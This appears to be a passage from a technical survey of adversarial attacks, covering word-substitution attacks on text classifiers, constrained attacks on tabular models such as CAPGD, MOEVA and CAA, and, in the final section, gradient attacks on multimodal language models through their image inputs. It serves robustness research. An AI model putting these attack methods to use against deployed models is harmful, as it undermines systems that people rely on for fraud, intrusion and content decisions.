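| Middle word | Embedding | Estimated change in margin | Predicted margin | True margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (1.0, −1.5) | – | – | 1.0 | positive |
| decent | (0.4, −1.5) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | positive |
| passable | (0.8, 1.0) | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | negative |

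The linear score ranks "decent" first, but only "passable" changes the label, because it switches the ReLU on. Running a forward pass on each of the two candidates gives the correct order.

The Hessian of this margin is zero, so it can't correct the ranking. Replacing the ReLU with the smooth GELU function doesn't help. The margin at "fine" is then 1.10, and the gradient predicts 1.22 for "passable". Adding the Hessian raises the prediction to 1.32, while the true value is −0.04. GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, and the first and second derivatives at −1.5 describe the dip. With other embeddings the Hessian would improve the estimate, but the attacker can't tell which case applies without running the network.

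### Whether a Hessian would help

Word substitutions are large steps. A one-hot encoding has a 1 for the current word and a 0 for every other, so a substitution changes two entries by their full range. An image attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by only about 3% of its range. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing even a single character often moved the network's representation of a word close to those of other words. After "Alps" became "llps", the nearest word was "lips". *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) examined the substitutions with the least effect and found that even their effects tended to grow from layer to layer, except at the last layer.

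Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, give three measurements of the error. They looked for word substitutions that lower the loss, using the same kind of score as an attack that raises it, but with the opposite sign. The estimates had the right sign but were roughly 11 to 300 times too small. In the worst case, the loss fell from 0.446 to 0.078, but the estimated fall was 0.0012. Curvature may not explain all of this, because their formula uses g·e_b and leaves out g·e_a, the term for the original word. Leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of words at one position, but it does affect the size of the estimate and comparisons between positions.

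An attacker needs only to rank the candidate word substitutions, so it doesn't matter if the estimates of their effects are all too small by the same factor. *DataDignity* (2026) uses a linear estimate to rank documents by their influence on a language model's answer. It blends each document's vector into the model's internal state with an adjustable weight, and the ranking is reliable if that weight is small enough. A word substitution always has a weight of 1, so an attacker cannot make the ranking reliable by reducing the weight.

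For a short list of candidate substitutions, testing each one directly takes less computation than using the Hessian. Running the substituted text takes one forward pass and gives the exact loss, while the second-order term requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes about two passes. The attacker also does not need the Hessian to combine substitutions, because they recompute the gradient after each one.

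A Hessian could be more useful for choosing the short list. With embeddings of 300 numbers, 300 Hessian-vector products give all the second derivatives for one position. This takes about 600 passes, after which the attacker can rescore a vocabulary of 30,000 words without running the model on each one. None of the text attacks described here uses this method. The ordinary Hessian added little in tests by Torop and colleagues on images, where the steps are much shorter.

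*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) gives a theoretical guarantee for greedy search. It treats the attack as choosing a set of changes. If each change adds less the more changes the attacker has already made, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The paper proves that two classes of text classifier have this property. The guarantee assumes the attacker knows the true effect of each change, which a linear score only estimates.

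Rules meant to preserve meaning can limit an attack more than the quality of the substitution ranking does. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level classifier of film reviews, they allowed only substitutes with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. With one or two substitutions, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly. They didn't test every permitted substitution, so it isn't clear how many adversarial examples the linear score missed.

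### Gradients and search on constrained tables

A row in a table has to obey rules. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, divide these into rules about which columns the attacker can change, upper and lower limits, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relationships between columns. For example, a loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. For $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, it is $332.14. If an attacker lowers the rate to 0.9%, the instalment must become $326.44, or the lender can reject the row before it reaches the model.

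Their gradient attack, CAPGD, adapts PGD to these rules. It subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss, shortens its steps as Auto-PGD does, and recalculates columns that depend on others after each step. Across four datasets and five kinds of network, it succeeded on 6,597 rows where two earlier gradient attacks had failed. The better of those two succeeded on only 132 rows in total. All three attacks are first-order, so the gain came from handling the rules and the step size better.

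Simonetto and colleagues then compared CAPGD with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that keeps a population of altered rows and favours those that mislead the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows that MOEVA and another search attack missed, while MOEVA succeeded on 953 that CAPGD and the other attack missed. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD found no adversarial examples, but MOEVA reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. They therefore combined CAPGD and MOEVA in an attack called CAA, which runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails.

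Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAPGD and CAA on newer models too. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers that read labelled rows and classify new ones without further training. The table gives accuracy on the class the attacker wants to disguise, first under CAPGD and then under CAA.

| Model | Loan applications | Phishing addresses | Hospital patients |
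|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.2 → 0.0 | 11.5 → 10.6 | 62.1 → 60.9 |
| STG | 56.1 → 52.6 | 71.5 → 56.9 | 64.2 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 7.3 → 0.3 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 7.9 → 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 36.9 → 5.6 | 9.4 → 8.3 | 47.5 → 46.0 |
| VIME | 3.6 → 2.8 | 54.4 → 47.1 | 50.7 → 50.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 22.4 → 9.0 | 47.6 → 25.2 | 49.2 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 18.5 → 10.2 | 82.9 → 20.2 | 38.2 → 30.5 |

Adding search lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in nine of the 21 cases and by more than ten in six. For TabICL on phishing addresses, it lowered accuracy by nearly 63 points. Gradient attacks can therefore miss far more on constrained tables than they did on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where exact search gained only about one point over PGD.

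More gradient steps don't make CAPGD as effective as MOEVA. Raising CAPGD's steps from 5 to 20 made little difference to the two transformers' accuracy, while raising MOEVA's iterations from 50 to 200 more than halved their accuracy on phishing addresses. But the two methods didn't use equal computation. In the 2024 tests, CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds and MOEVA took 48 to 165.

### When the rules decide the result

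An attack that ignores the rules for valid data until the end can make a vulnerable model look safe. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attacked a neural network trained on loan data, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on rescaled columns. It counted the valid rows on which the attack changed the network's prediction and averaged the counts over three runs.

| How the attack handled the rules | Valid rows with a changed prediction |
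|---|---|
| Ignored them, then discarded invalid rows | 3.7 |
| Recalculated the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 |
| Also left alone columns that a borrower can't control | 2,832.3 |

The last row is surprising because the more restricted attacker succeeded more often. An attacker free to edit every column could have made the same edits, so the less restricted gradient attack must have missed at least 761 vulnerable rows on average. This comparison reveals the misses without a verifier. About 22% of the rows the less restricted attack produced were invalid, presumably because it changed columns whose rules it didn't repair.

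The budget itself can rule out some changes. Zeng and colleagues repair a category by setting its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower a 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. Unless the encoding is rescaled, the repair therefore always restores the original category, and the attack cannot change a card type, whatever order of derivative it uses.

Gradient-free attacks also fail when they ignore the rules that valid data must follow. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predictions, on a network-intrusion detector. It changed 81.8% of predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that must contain 0 or 1. The share of changed predictions fell to 0.12% after they gave unrealistic rows less weight. A version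 that enforced the rules changed 42.9% of predictions, and none of its rows had to be given less weight.

That detector was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. A tree's output changes only in steps, so neither derivative helps, but search still works. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, CAA reduced the accuracy of XGBoost, another tree-based model, from 97.4% to 16.3% on phishing addresses, even though CAA's gradient stage doesn't apply to trees. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, finds that researchers still don't clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic constraints.

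### Text and image inputs to the same model

For large language models, *Position* (2025) argues that gradient-based methods are less effective on text than on images, but that exploring the huge space of possible texts is impractical. Neither approach therefore has the clear advantage that PGD has on images.

Many language models now accept images as well as text, and image inputs can be treated as continuous. An attacker with the weights can therefore take short gradient steps on the image, even though the text can change only in jumps. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but rounding to one moves a value by at most a sixteenth of a perturbation budget of 8/255. The nearest permitted word, by contrast, may be far from the point a gradient step reaches. Such a model's robustness to changes in its text is therefore weak evidence of its robustness to changes in its images.
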